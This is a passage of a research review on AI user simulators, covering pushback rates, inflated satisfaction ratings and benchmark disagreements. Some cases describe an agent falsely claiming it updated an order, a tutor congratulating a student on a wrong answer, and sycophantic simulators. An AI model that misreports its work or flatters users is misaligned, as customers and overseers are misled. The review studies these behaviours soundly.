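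Huang's main simulator was Luna, a GPT-6 model from OpenAI. The main comparison uses 1,777 conversations in which both the real user and Luna replied.

| | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Stance effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| Sol 6.1 (also OpenAI) | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
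| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Luna's stance gap is about −12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −17 to −8. Sol 6.1 and the two larger Claude models came closer to the human difference, but they pushed back even more often than Luna overall. Only Haiku pushed back less than people did. The Claude models wrote replies for only about 200 conversations, too few to tell whether their stance effects differ from people's.

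Luna did react to challenges, but often in a way that the pushback label excludes. After 21.2% of challenges, it said that the assistant had misunderstood the request ("I meant …"), compared with 5.7% for real users. After endorsements, the rates were 3.5% for Luna and 2.8% for real users. When a Claude model read 40 of Luna's corrections, it classed 19 as new interpretations of the request, many of them invented, and another 19 as the same request in other words. Counting 30% to 50% of these corrections as pushback would shrink the stance gap to between −8 and −5 points, and counting all of them would eliminate it. The finding that Luna reacts equally to challenges and endorsements therefore depends heavily on how many corrections a coder counts as pushback.

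#### Checking facts instead of defending a position

Huang also had a model judge whether the assistant's position was correct. For a challenge, this meant asking whether the assistant was right to object, and for an endorsement, whether the user's claim was right in the first place. The results suggest what Luna was reacting to:

| Share of users who pushed back | Real users | Luna |
|---|---|---|
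| Challenge, assistant judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, assistant judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, assistant judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, assistant judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mainly objected when the assistant disagreed with them, while Luna mainly objected when the assistant was wrong. Luna also argued against the position it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the user believed that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why it fails.

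If an assistant endorsed a user's mistaken belief, Luna would object in 58% of cases and a person in 12%. Luna's reaction may be more useful than a person's for making the assistant more accurate, but it is a very poor predictor of whether a real user would be satisfied.

The contrast is less sharp under a different judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 decided which challenges were correct, pushback was about twice as common after incorrect challenges as after correct ones, both for real users (27% vs. 14%) and for Luna (50% vs. 25%).

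Luna also acknowledged the assistant's message far more often than people did. It did so after 15.9% of challenges, compared with 2.1% for real users, and after 26.0% of endorsements, compared with 5.5%. The paper doesn't define acknowledgement, but says its codebook will come with the code. The label could cover thanks, agreement or "I see", so these figures can't show that Luna was more satisfied or more willing to concede.

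They do suggest that Luna is more responsive in general. If the three labels don't overlap, pushback, acknowledgement and claims of being misunderstood account for about 64% of its messages after a challenge, compared with about 28% of real users' messages. Most people did something else, such as asking a follow-up question or changing the subject, which the simulators never did.

#### How far the result can be trusted

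Huang is the study's only author, and models assigned all of its labels. Sol 6.1 labeled which messages were pushback, including its own messages and those of Luna, a model from the same company. On samples of 100 conversations, Luna's stance gap was also negative when Claude Opus was the judge, but it was +2 points when Claude Sonnet was.

The conversations are also unusual, because the challenges came from the top 0.6% of a keyword-based ranking that favours very explicit ones. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8–10% of real users pushed back. Huang found the endorsements by a different procedure, so they differ from the challenges in topic and period. Users were not randomly assigned to be challenged or endorsed, whereas ConvApparel randomly assigned users to its agents. Within the largest batch from a single procedure, the stance gap falls to −8 points and its confidence interval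 barely excludes zero.

The main comparison excludes users who didn't reply, and real users left slightly more often after a challenge. In a random sample of 300 conversations, Huang counted leaving as not pushing back, and Luna's gap widened to −17 points.

### Are simulators too agreeable after all?

Four of Huang's five simulators pushed back more than people did. In the τ-bench comparisons, simulated customers were more polite and less accusatory than people. Chen found that simulators made people who ended up not buying sound too interested. The studies differ in their measures, models, prompts and user tasks.

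The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. A user can be courteous and argumentative in the same message, and Luna exceeded people in both acknowledgement and pushback. Huang's judge may also have missed more human objections than simulated ones, because people write more tersely. On a separate public collection of conversations, the judge found only about 45% of the disagreements, and about 86% of its flags were correct. If it performed the same on Huang's real users, their true average pushback rate would be about 27% instead of 14%. That would match Luna's rate, provided that the judge caught nearly all of Luna's objections, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would still be well above people. This correction is rough because it comes from a different kind of conversation, but it does make the excess pushback less certain than the effect of correctness, which rests on comparisons among Luna's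 own messages.

Newer models may argue more. Only Haiku 4.5, the oldest of Huang's simulators, pushed back less than people, though it is also a small model. Kirk and colleagues' simulated users, which ran on the older GPT-4o, also discussed opinions and agreed far too much. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, an agent's success rate changed by nearly nine points, so a new generation can make a large difference by itself. But age can't be the whole explanation, since Chen found the excess interest in a study from 2026.

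Prompts matter too, but their effects are hard to predict. When Huang told Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed, its stance effect rose to 12 points, close to the 10 points for real users in the same conversations. Pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3% after endorsements of incorrect claims but barely changed after incorrect challenges. Luna may just have been following the instruction about agreement. Showing it real replies to similar challenges or endorsements lowered its overall pushback to about 24% but left the stance effect at zero. ConvApparel's role-playing simulator stayed patient although it was prompted to expect growing annoyance.

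Differences in task may be the most useful explanation, because the same simulator could be too compliant on one task and too argumentative on another. Huang chose conversations in which the user had made a claim, so there was always a claim to check. A customer returning an air purifier makes no such claim, and neither does a parent who writes "Busy" to a sales agent. ConvApparel's unhelpful agent mostly wasted people's time with irrelevant questions and trivia, so a simulator that looks for factual errors would find little to object to. No study has tested the same simulator on both kinds of task. If this explanation is right, simulated users will be most lenient about failures that people notice because they are bored, in a hurry or unwilling to buy.

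## Are simulated ratings inflated, and against what standard?

Training usually rewards an agent for the user's rating rather than the tone of the messages, and a polite customer can still give a low score. Zhou and colleagues therefore ended each conversation in their τ-bench study with a survey for the person who had played the customer, and had language models answer the same questions. They break down the results for one model, GPT-5.1, which gave higher ratings than people did for how the conversation felt, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had done the job.

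| Survey question | Answer options | GPT-5.1's average minus people's | As a share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 | 55% |
| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 | 21% |
| Overall performance | 5 | about +0.7 | 18% |
| Did it complete your task? | 5 | −0.15 | about −4% |

The scales differ in length, so the raw differences are hard to compare. The options for human-likeness were "no", "partially" and "yes", so a gap of 1.11 is more than half the scale. Since GPT-5.1's average could not be above "yes", people's average must have been below "partially". But a customer can be happy with an agent that sounds like a machine, so the questions about reuse and overall performance are closer measures of satisfaction. On those, GPT-5.1's ratings were too high by about a fifth of the range.

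The result for task completion is harder to interpret. One of the five possible answers was that the agent could not do the task because of company policy and had clearly explained why. The paper doesn't report what number was assigned to that answer, and the choice of number could easily move an average by 0.15.

It is also unclear whether GPT-5.1 was acting as a simulated user or an evaluator. The paper uses both terms and doesn't include the rating prompt. It says that people and models rated the same interactions. If those were conversations that people had held, GPT-5.1 was in practice an external judge of someone else's experience, and a simulated customer's polite messages can't have caused the high ratings. A simulator might give even higher ratings to a conversation it helped to write.

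Part of the gap may come from the participants' chat window, which displayed some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and database lookups. Some participants said this made the agent's replies seem long-winded. If GPT-5.1 read only the messages, it judged the conversation without this extra text.

For the other models, Zhou and colleagues report only the average size of the disagreement with people, which ranged from 22% to 38% of the scale, compared with 28% for GPT-5.1. This measure doesn't distinguish overly harsh ratings from overly generous ones, so it can't confirm the paper's claim that the other models generally show the same pattern.

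### Data with few dissatisfied users

A developer who checks only how often a model predicts the right satisfaction label could miss this kind of inflation, because almost nobody in older datasets is dissatisfied. *CAUSE* (Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) used Sun and colleagues' satisfaction ratings for two collections of booking and service dialogues, MultiWOZ and SGD. It counted ratings of 1 and 2 as dissatisfied and all others as satisfied. Only about 6% of the ratings counted as dissatisfied, since the many neutral 3s were grouped with the satisfied ratings.

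To get more dissatisfied examples, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the assistant's last reply so that the label would flip, usually from satisfied to dissatisfied. Human annotators checked the results, and the researchers kept only the dialogues whose label had flipped. They then tested BERT, an older type of language model, which they had trained on the original ratings. It was right 95.3% of the time on the original MultiWOZ test set and 3.5% of the time on the flipped set. A program that always answered "satisfied" would get the same two scores.

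Two small chat models given only a few examples in their prompts did much better on the flipped dialogues than on the originals. One of them, Zephyr, was right on 89% of the flipped dialogues and 74% of the originals. The paper's accuracy and recall figures imply that Zephyr caught only 15 of the 40 dissatisfied cases (38%) in the original data, compared with about 89% of those that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4's bad replies were apparently much easier to spot than the ones that had disappointed the original annotators, so a simulator that reacts to an obvious, made-up failure may still overlook ordinary ones.

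### Satisfied readers, failed tasks

If people were often satisfied with an agent that had failed them, even a simulator that matched their ratings perfectly would be a poor guide. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) investigated this at Amazon. They tested a common way of choosing between two versions of an agent: simulated customers talk to both, a language model scores the transcripts, and the company releases the version with the higher score.

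They used τ²-bench, which has airline and retail customers like its predecessor, τ-bench. A program determines whether the agent succeeded, mainly by comparing the final state of the company's database with the expected one. In the retail tasks, a language model also checks some further requirements, but this check changed the result in only 4.5% of the conversations where it applied.

Three annotators each read the same 150 transcripts. The customers were simulated and had one of six personalities, ranging from courteous to rude. The annotators saw only what a customer would see, didn't know whether the agent had succeeded, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. Their instructions were to rate how it felt to be served and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. Bodhwani and colleagues counted a rating of 5 or more as satisfied:

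| Panel's rating | Agent failed | Agent succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All transcripts | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The panel was satisfied with 23 of the 86 failed conversations, a false satisfaction rate of 27%. It was also satisfied with 27% of the successful ones, so its satisfaction gave no clue to whether the agent had succeeded. The headline figure of 57.5% is a different measure, the share of satisfied conversations in which the agent had failed. It depends heavily on how often the agents failed in this sample, and would be lower with better agents even if the annotators were just as bad at noticing failure.

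The 57.5% comes from only 40 satisfied conversations, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. Across all 150 transcripts, the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, which makes a strong positive link unlikely. The three annotators agreed well with one another, so careless rating doesn't explain this. They also rated how helpful the agent seemed, and 63% of the conversations with high helpfulness scores had failed.

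In one of the failures, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, V-neck shirt in polyester. The agent said it had made both changes, but it had left one order unchanged. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. They could not have detected the mistake from the messages. A real customer would find out when the wrong shirt arrived and might then want to change the rating.

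#### When the agent stops halfway

Bodhwani and colleagues also made an agent worse on purpose. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in twelve set-ups that differed only in settings such as the maximum reply length or the number of steps allowed. The success rate was 0.66 in the three good set-ups and 0.05 in the four degraded ones. The panel's average satisfaction fell only from about 3.8 to 3.3, which they describe as nearly flat.

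Ratings varied widely among the four degraded set-ups behind that average. Three had tight limits on reply length, which could cut the agent off mid-message. The panel gave these between 2.7 and 3.1, lower than any of the eight working set-ups. The fourth had no unusual length limit but had to stop after six steps, so its conversations read well but ended before the work was done. It never completed a task, yet its average of 4.6 was the second highest of all twelve, so the panel penalized broken messages but not unfinished work. Each set-up's average probably rests on about a dozen transcripts, but the claim that satisfaction carries "essentially no information" about success still seems too strong for visibly broken agents.

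These results also make the negative correlation puzzling. The degraded set-ups nearly always failed and had lower ratings on average, which should have produced a positive correlation. If the panel read similar numbers of transcripts from each set-up, it must have rated the working agents' successes lower than their failures. This may be because the benchmark counts a correct refusal as a success when a customer asks for something that company policy forbids, although the customer leaves with nothing. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent earned the reward in 81% of the conversations where participants said that policy had prevented the task. Bodhwani and colleagues don't report refusals separately, so this explanation is a guess.

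### What changes with more evidence, or more conversations

Bodhwani and colleagues then had language models give two kinds of score to about 3,700 conversations from 25 agent configurations, built on models from six companies. For the first, a model played an ordinary shopper and rated how the conversation felt, seeing only the messages. For the second, a model acting as a judge also saw the customer's goal and every action the agent took in the database, and had to put company policy and solving the problem ahead of good manners. The judge never saw the official result, but it could check whether the agent had done what it claimed.

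Overall, 40.2% of the conversations failed, compared with 32.7% of those that satisfied the imagined shopper and 20.0% of those that the judge approved. Much of the judge's advantage probably comes from its access to the agent's actions, though it also had instructions to look for success.

The simulated shopper's ratings carried a little information, because the conversations it liked failed somewhat less often than average. The same was true in a smaller retail test that included the degraded set-ups, where 68% of all conversations failed, compared with 53% of those that satisfied the shopper. When a model from another company played the customers, the figures were 79% and 70%. Bodhwani and colleagues compare the failure rates among satisfying conversations with the 20% they would tolerate from a good judge, which makes satisfaction look less informative than comparing them with the overall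 failure rates does. In the large test, however, the full range of the shopper's scores was no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

Averages over many conversations are much more informative than individual scores. Bodhwani and colleagues ranked the 25 agents by the judge's average score, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by success. The imagined shopper's published average satisfaction ratings give a correlation of about 0.84. Averaging evens out the effects of a rude customer or a hard task. Weak models also tend to fail more often and write worse, so satisfaction can rank agents correctly even if no rater notices a failure.

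The rankings are least reliable for agents of similar quality, which are the ones a developer usually has to choose between. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 0.1, the judge preferred the less successful one 31% of the time and the imagined shopper did so 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the gap was larger, the error rates were 0.9% for the judge and 10.4% for the imagined shopper.

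Some of the 31% disagreement may be due to noise in the benchmark. Each agent's measured success rate has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.06, so the benchmark may rank two agents in the wrong order if they differ by less than 0.05. The judge disagreed with the benchmark on 45% of such pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the 31% estimate is 12% to 50%.

### When the customer and the benchmark disagree

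Bodhwani and colleagues treat the benchmark's result as correct and conclude that satisfaction is misleading. Zhou and colleagues found a similar mismatch but blamed the benchmark. Their participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with zero reward successful. They judged 33% of the rewarded conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful, leaving about 67% they considered successful. Participants therefore reported success about as often when the benchmark recorded a failure as when it recorded a success. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance also hardly differed between the two groups of conversations.

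The participants may have been mistaken, like the readers of the T-shirt conversation. They could have checked the database lookups on their screens for errors, but they had little reason to, because an error would have had no real consequences for them.

The benchmark can be wrong too. It compares the final database with one expected state, so an agent that solves the problem in another acceptable way may score zero. It also measures success against the instruction sheet rather than what the customer asked for. Suppose the sheet tells a participant to return a lamp and exchange a kettle, but she forgets the kettle. The agent handles the return, she reports success, and the benchmark records a failure. Customers outside a study have no instruction sheet, so for them an agent that does everything they ask has succeeded.

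Forgotten instructions are a weaker explanation for Bodhwani and colleagues' results, because simulated customers follow their instructions more closely. But the annotators in their study read conversations they had not taken part in. A reader's satisfaction is a poor substitute for a customer's, since outsiders' estimates of satisfaction in the ConvApparel shopping study correlated only weakly with what shoppers reported.

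A simulator had also written half of what the annotators read. In one failed airline conversation, the simulated customer signs off with "That's everything I needed. Thank you so much!" A reader will probably assume from this that the conversation went well. The simulator's agreeableness may therefore have raised the human ratings that were meant to be the standard. When Bodhwani and colleagues changed the simulator, only language models scored the new conversations, so that test can't show how much the simulator affected the annotators' ratings.

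The customers in Zhou and colleagues' study were real people who rated their own conversations, and their ratings were just as weakly linked to success. Reading someone else's conversation therefore can't fully explain the weak link. But both studies use versions of the same benchmark, so they may share its faults.

Bodhwani and colleagues' only evidence from outside that family is a set of 50 conversations in which people worked on maths problems with an AI tutor. People rated 31 of these at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those 31 ended with a wrong answer. In one problem, 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor gave the total as 165 passes instead of 330 and congratulated the student, who rated the conversation 10 out of 10. The student was plainly mistaken, since the problem has one right answer. However, the paper doesn't report how many of all 50 conversations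 ended with a wrong answer, so it can't show whether high ratings were more common after correct ones.

Mistaken customers and faulty success labels both exist, but neither study shows which is more common. Finding out would require comparing the customer's messages with the final database for each disagreement.

### Three errors behind one number

When a simulated user is satisfied with a conversation that the benchmark counts as a failure, there are three possible errors:

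- **Leniency of the simulator:** a real user would have been dissatisfied.
- **Weak link between satisfaction and success:** a real user would have been satisfied too, although the agent failed.
- **Error in the success label:** the agent actually did what the user wanted.

A raw false satisfaction rate mixes all three. In an invented example, a benchmark marks 100 conversations as failures, and the simulated user is satisfied with 60 of them. A careful check finds that 20 of the 100 were really successes, and that the simulated user was satisfied with 18 of those. Of the 80 real failures, the simulated user was satisfied with 42, and real users would have been satisfied with 24.

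| | Satisfied conversations | False satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, original labels | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Simulated user, corrected labels | 42 of 80 | 52.5% |
| Real users, corrected labels | 24 of 80 | 30% |

Leniency accounts for the 22.5-point gap between the simulated user and real users. The remaining 30% would persist even if the simulator imitated customers perfectly. A developer who attributed the whole 60% to the simulator would make it far harsher than any real customer.

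Measuring leniency alone requires ratings of the same conversations from both the simulator and the people who took part. Zhou and colleagues' survey comes closest, with a gap of about a fifth of the scale for reuse and overall performance. Bodhwani and colleagues' results suggest a smaller gap. The imagined shopper's ratings average about 0.6 points above the panel's across the twelve set-ups, or a tenth of the seven-point scale's range. This comparison is rough because the panel read only some of the conversations. The shopper's ratings were still good at predicting which conversations people would prefer, with a correlation of about 0.85.

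Leniency also depends on the model. In the same study, GPT-5.5 graded about 0.8 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 when both acted as the judge. If GPT-5.5 also rated lower by a similar amount as a shopper, its ratings would be no more generous than the panel's. Opus also favoured agents built on Claude models. Its scores exceeded GPT-5.5's by 0.75 points more for those agents than for others. A measurement of leniency therefore applies to a particular model rating particular agents.

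Human ratings are the right standard for a simulator meant to predict what customers will think of an assistant. If the goal is an assistant that gets orders right, the reward must also depend on what the assistant did. A simulated customer who objected to the unchanged T-shirt order would give a more useful reward but be less realistic, because a real customer could not have known about the mistake yet.

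## Why do instruction-tuned models play contented users?

Most of the agreeable simulators described so far started out as assistants, so the obvious explanation is that they go on behaving like assistants when a prompt asks them to play the user. There are three other plausible explanations, and more than one may be right. Each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | If it is right … | Tests so far |
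|---|---|---|
| Habits from assistant training carry over into the user role | a model without that training should play a less agreeable user | Several comparisons of models with and without it, mostly of how human they sound |
| People who lose interest fall silent and leave few examples | a simulator that learns where real users left should leave more like them | One training experiment |
| The simulator has a fixed goal and may stop only on reaching it | a simulator that can drop its goal should lose interest as often as people do | Indirect evidence only |
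| The simulator knows more than a real user | a simulator that knows less should be confused and dissatisfied more often | Indirect evidence only |

### Habits from assistant training

Developers train assistants to be patient, polite and helpful, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. If these habits are general, they should also appear outside conversation, and researchers have looked for them with personality tests.

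In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness, and varied how many questions a model saw at once. GPT-4's average agreeableness rose from 3.64 out of 5 with one question at a time to 4.41 with twenty, an increase of 1.2 standard deviations in human scores. Its answers apparently became more flattering once it could identify the questions as a personality test, since telling it so outright had about the same effect as showing it five questions together. Reversing the wording of the items roughly halved the bias, so part of it may be a tendency to agree with any statement.

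Every model showed the bias, and larger and newer ones generally showed more of it. But the models were answering as themselves, not as customers. All of them had also been through assistant training, so the study can't show that this training caused the bias. People also flatter themselves on personality tests, and a model could learn that from human writing. Questionnaires may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Chen cites a comparison of 25 models in which their self-descriptions failed to predict how they ranked on actual behaviour.

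Newer studies also leave the cause open. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) compares honest answers with answers meant to make a good impression, using nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. This measures how far a model can slant its answers on request, not whether it does so unasked. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred people's personalities from their stated preferences. It recognised every high trait but was right about low ones at most 40% of the time. A simulator with this fault might play a disagreeable user too pleasantly because it had misread the description. The paper attributes the fault to training on human preferences but does not test a model without that training.

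Evidence also suggests that a role can override a model's usual manner. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), most of the 13 models were less sycophantic when playing a persona than when answering without one, though more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of them.

### Models before and after assistant training

A better test is to compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with two small Llama models in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model on the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations, adding a marker at the end of each conversation so that the models could also learn when people leave. For comparison, they also prompted the instruction-tuned versions to play a user without further training.

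They then ran these tests, among others:

- **Ending:** does the simulator stop where the real user stopped? The score (F1) penalises both missed and premature endings.
- **Naturalness:** how confident is an AI-text detector that a person wrote the simulator's first message?
- **Keeping to its role:** the simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. The simulator passes if it doesn't offer one.
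- **Keeping to its goal:** the assistant can't answer a question and suggests another topic. The simulator passes if it insists on its question.

The 8-billion-parameter model scored as follows, out of 100:

| | Instruction-tuned, only prompted | Instruction-tuned, then trained on users | Base, then trained on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 4 | 57 | 64 |
| Naturalness | 0 | 57 | 80 |
| Keeping to its role | 63 | 95 | 94 |
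| Keeping to its goal | 78 | 98 | 95 |

Most of the improvement came from training on real users, whether the researchers started from the base model or the instruction-tuned one. Starting from the base model further helped the simulators sound human and, to a lesser extent, end conversations. So some effects of assistant training remained even after training on hundreds of thousands of real conversations.

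The last row fits poorly with the carry-over explanation. The researchers suggest that prompted assistants accept a change of topic because they are sycophantic. If sycophancy had survived the training on real users, the model that started as an assistant should have been easier to divert, but it was slightly harder to divert. Of the behaviors tested, accepting a change of topic is also the closest to agreeableness. None of the tests measured satisfaction or how often the simulator complained.

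Other comparisons mostly favour base models, again on measures other than satisfaction. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested seven pairs of models on five collections of conversations. Base models predicted human messages about as well as their own, whereas instruction-tuned models predicted their own far better. Kang and colleagues conclude that the known faults of simulators, including sycophancy, come from assistant training and not from language models as such. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a base model also behaved slightly more like real users than its instruction-tuned counterpart, but the comparison covered only one pair of models on one writing task.

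In the largest comparison, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models on more than 10,000 human choices in games. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining and negotiation, base models were the better predictors by nearly ten to one. Models with assistant training did better in one-shot games and in the first round of longer ones. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this training moves models towards what people ought to do and away from how people respond to past treatment, for instance by retaliating. If the same holds in chat, which nobody has checked, a simulator's reaction to the third bad answer will be less realistic than its reaction to the first.

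Base models aren't clearly better in practice, though. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous and colleagues found that prompted base models were worse than prompted instruction-tuned ones at predicting what users wrote. This conflicts with Kang and colleagues' findings, but the prompts may explain the difference, since Naous and colleagues had chosen the instruction-tuned models' prompt for its results on WildChat. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that base models sometimes produce unrelated text and lose track of what the person wanted.

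### Examples that silence doesn't leave

People who lose interest often just stop writing, and the conversation log ends there. Chen argues that the data used to train assistants therefore contains very little stalling, deflection or silence. A model that has to play a reluctant parent falls back on the closest behavior it has learned, which is thinking the offer over.

*Flipping the Dialogue* comes close to a direct test by using an end marker, which lets a model learn when a user stops replying. The marker had a large effect. Models that were prompted without this training scored between 1 and 15 on ending conversations. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, and it was usually right when it ended a conversation but seldom ended one.

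Part of that difference may come from the instructions. The prompted models were told to leave once they believed they had achieved their goal, while real people leave for many reasons. The marker is also the same whether the user got the answer or gave up. A simulator trained on it learns when people leave but not how they felt, so the experiment can't show that missing examples make simulators contented.

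Chen goes further and says the simulator lacks "a behavioral mode" for disengaging. That seems too strong, since telling the simulator it could be uninterested restored most of the missing resistance among non-buyers. It could refuse but didn't by default. The claim about training data remains conjecture because Chen didn't examine or change that data.

### A goal the simulator cannot drop

In τ-bench, as Chen points out, the simulated customer signals to stop only once it has achieved what its instructions ask. Every conversation the customer chooses to end therefore looks to a developer like a success. A customer who would have given up keeps trying until some outside limit stops the conversation.

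This must partly explain why simulated users walk out less often than real ones, but it doesn't explain why they are more polite. The people who played τ-bench customers had the same goals and were much less polite than GPT-4o. Simulators can also show too much interest without a fixed goal. Chen's simulated parents weren't told to buy anything and still sounded too keen. A proper test would run the same simulator with and without permission to abandon its goal, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

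### Knowing too much

A real user may not know which order number the agent needs or whether an explanation makes sense. A simulator is given its task in writing and can follow almost anything an assistant says. Its conversations go more smoothly, so it may have less to complain about.

Some of the simulators' behaviour fits this explanation. On 50 of the τ-bench tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people, although if its conversations were shorter, that alone would produce some of the difference. The role test in *Flipping the Dialogue* provides stronger evidence. When the assistant asked the user to answer the user's own question, GPT-4o offered an answer about 61% of the time. The researchers interpret this as slipping back into the assistant's role, but it could equally be that the model knows the answer,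 and a user who can already answer the question has little reason to be annoyed that the assistant can't.

*Flipping the Dialogue* also shows how much the way a user reveals information can affect an assistant's success. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6% on maths and programming tasks when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% with the trained simulator. The trained simulator conveyed somewhat less of the necessary information, repeated itself more and often added its own requirements, such as a name for the function. But some of the difficulty came from the experiment's design, because the researchers discarded any of the simulator's messages longer than 25 words, which tended to reveal the whole problem. The experiment also doesn't measure the simulated user's satisfaction when the assistant failed.

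The one experiment that removed knowledge from the simulator had the opposite of the expected effect. In *PersonaForge* (2026), simulated users without hidden background information put everything into their first message, while those with it revealed their situation gradually. Perhaps a simulator with less background has nothing left to reveal later. Either way, cutting down the prompt is not a reliable way to make a simulated user less forthcoming.

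It remains a conjecture that excess knowledge makes simulators contented. Chen's results also limit this explanation, because the simulator in that study took over conversations midway and knew less than the real parents did. Knowledge can even make a simulator harder to please. Huang's simulator, for example, objected to false claims that real users did not challenge.

### Do better assistants make better users?

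If contentment came from a lack of skill at acting, more capable models should be better at playing users. The abstract of *Flipping the Dialogue* claims the reverse, that "better assistants yield worse simulators". The clearest evidence for this is GPT-4o's results compared with those of its smaller sibling:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | 15 | 1 |
| Keeping to its role | 80 | 39 |
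| Keeping to its goal | 89 | 71 |

The researchers attribute this to the assistant's role still being ingrained in these models. After training on data from real users, by contrast, the larger Llama beat the smaller one on all six measures, so capability helps a model play users if it has learned from them.

The general claim is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only two pairs of prompted models. According to the paper's text, the larger model did better on two of the six measures in the GPT pair and one in the Llama pair, but the paper's table shows it ahead on three in each. Two of the Llama leads are tiny. The larger Llama was much better than the smaller one at keeping to its goal (78 against 55) but worse at predicting real users' words. On WildChat, the larger base model was also worse at this than the smaller base model, so assistant training can't be the whole reason.

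Zhou and colleagues tested a much larger sample of 31 simulators. They combined four behaviour scores, one score for how often the agent succeeded and one for survey ratings into an index of how closely each simulator resembled people. They then compared this index with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A higher rating reliably went with a more faithful simulator only in the GPT series, where the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. In the Gemini family, the index fell from 74.7 for 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the far more capable 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 66.0.

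Much of Gemini's decline comes from its reactions to errors, where its similarity to people fell from 76.9 to 45.3. The score doesn't show whether the newer model complains too little or too much. It can also heavily penalise small differences in rare behaviour. A simulator that never used an accusatory word would get zero on that measure even if people used one in only 1% of their messages.

Training on real users didn't produce a good simulated customer either. The trained simulator from *Flipping the Dialogue* scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability to follow complex instructions. Its reactions to errors were still the third closest to people's among the 31 simulators, which suggests that it learned something about dissatisfaction that most larger models don't show by default.

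The gap in style persists in recent models. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol conveyed its goals well, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed as human on at least one of three detectors. Their own simulator reached 71.8%. They built it from a small instruction-tuned Llama, which they trained first on real users' messages and then with a reward for fooling a detector. Training can evidently overcome the handicap of starting from an assistant, at least for style.

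Capability seems to help a simulator predict when a user would object. In later work on simulators that rate the assistant, Naous and colleagues measured how well simulated criticism coincided with criticism from real users. Prompted Gemma 3 models improved with size, from 57.3 at 4 billion parameters to 72.4 at 27 billion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 79.0, above every simulator they had trained. The smallest model was barely useful, since a simulator that criticised every answer would have scored about 53. Over the same range of sizes, the similarity of the Gemma models' wording to people's fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while the trained versions scored between 0.75 and 0.86.

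Gemini's lead may be inflated, because it had also labelled the real users' reactions and judged the simulated ones. But the Gemma models had no such advantage, and their results suggest that a larger assistant is better at recognising when a person would be dissatisfied, even though it still doesn't write like a person.

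## When does an inflated rating change what an assistant learns?

GRPO compares each conversation only with others that began from the same opening. A simulator can therefore be far too generous and still teach an assistant exactly what real users would have taught it, as long as every conversation in a group benefits equally from the generosity. (The numbers in the worked examples below are invented illustrations.)

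Suppose a simulator adds the same amount c to every reward r. The group's mean also rises by c, so each conversation stays at the same distance from it:

(r + c) − (mean + c) = r − mean

The standard deviation depends only on these distances, so neither it nor the advantages change. If real users would rate three conversations 2, 3 and 4 and the simulator rates them 3, 4 and 5, both sets of ratings give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

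The inflation can even differ between groups. A simulator that rates cover letters one point too high and code two points too high does no harm, because the algorithm never compares a letter with a program.

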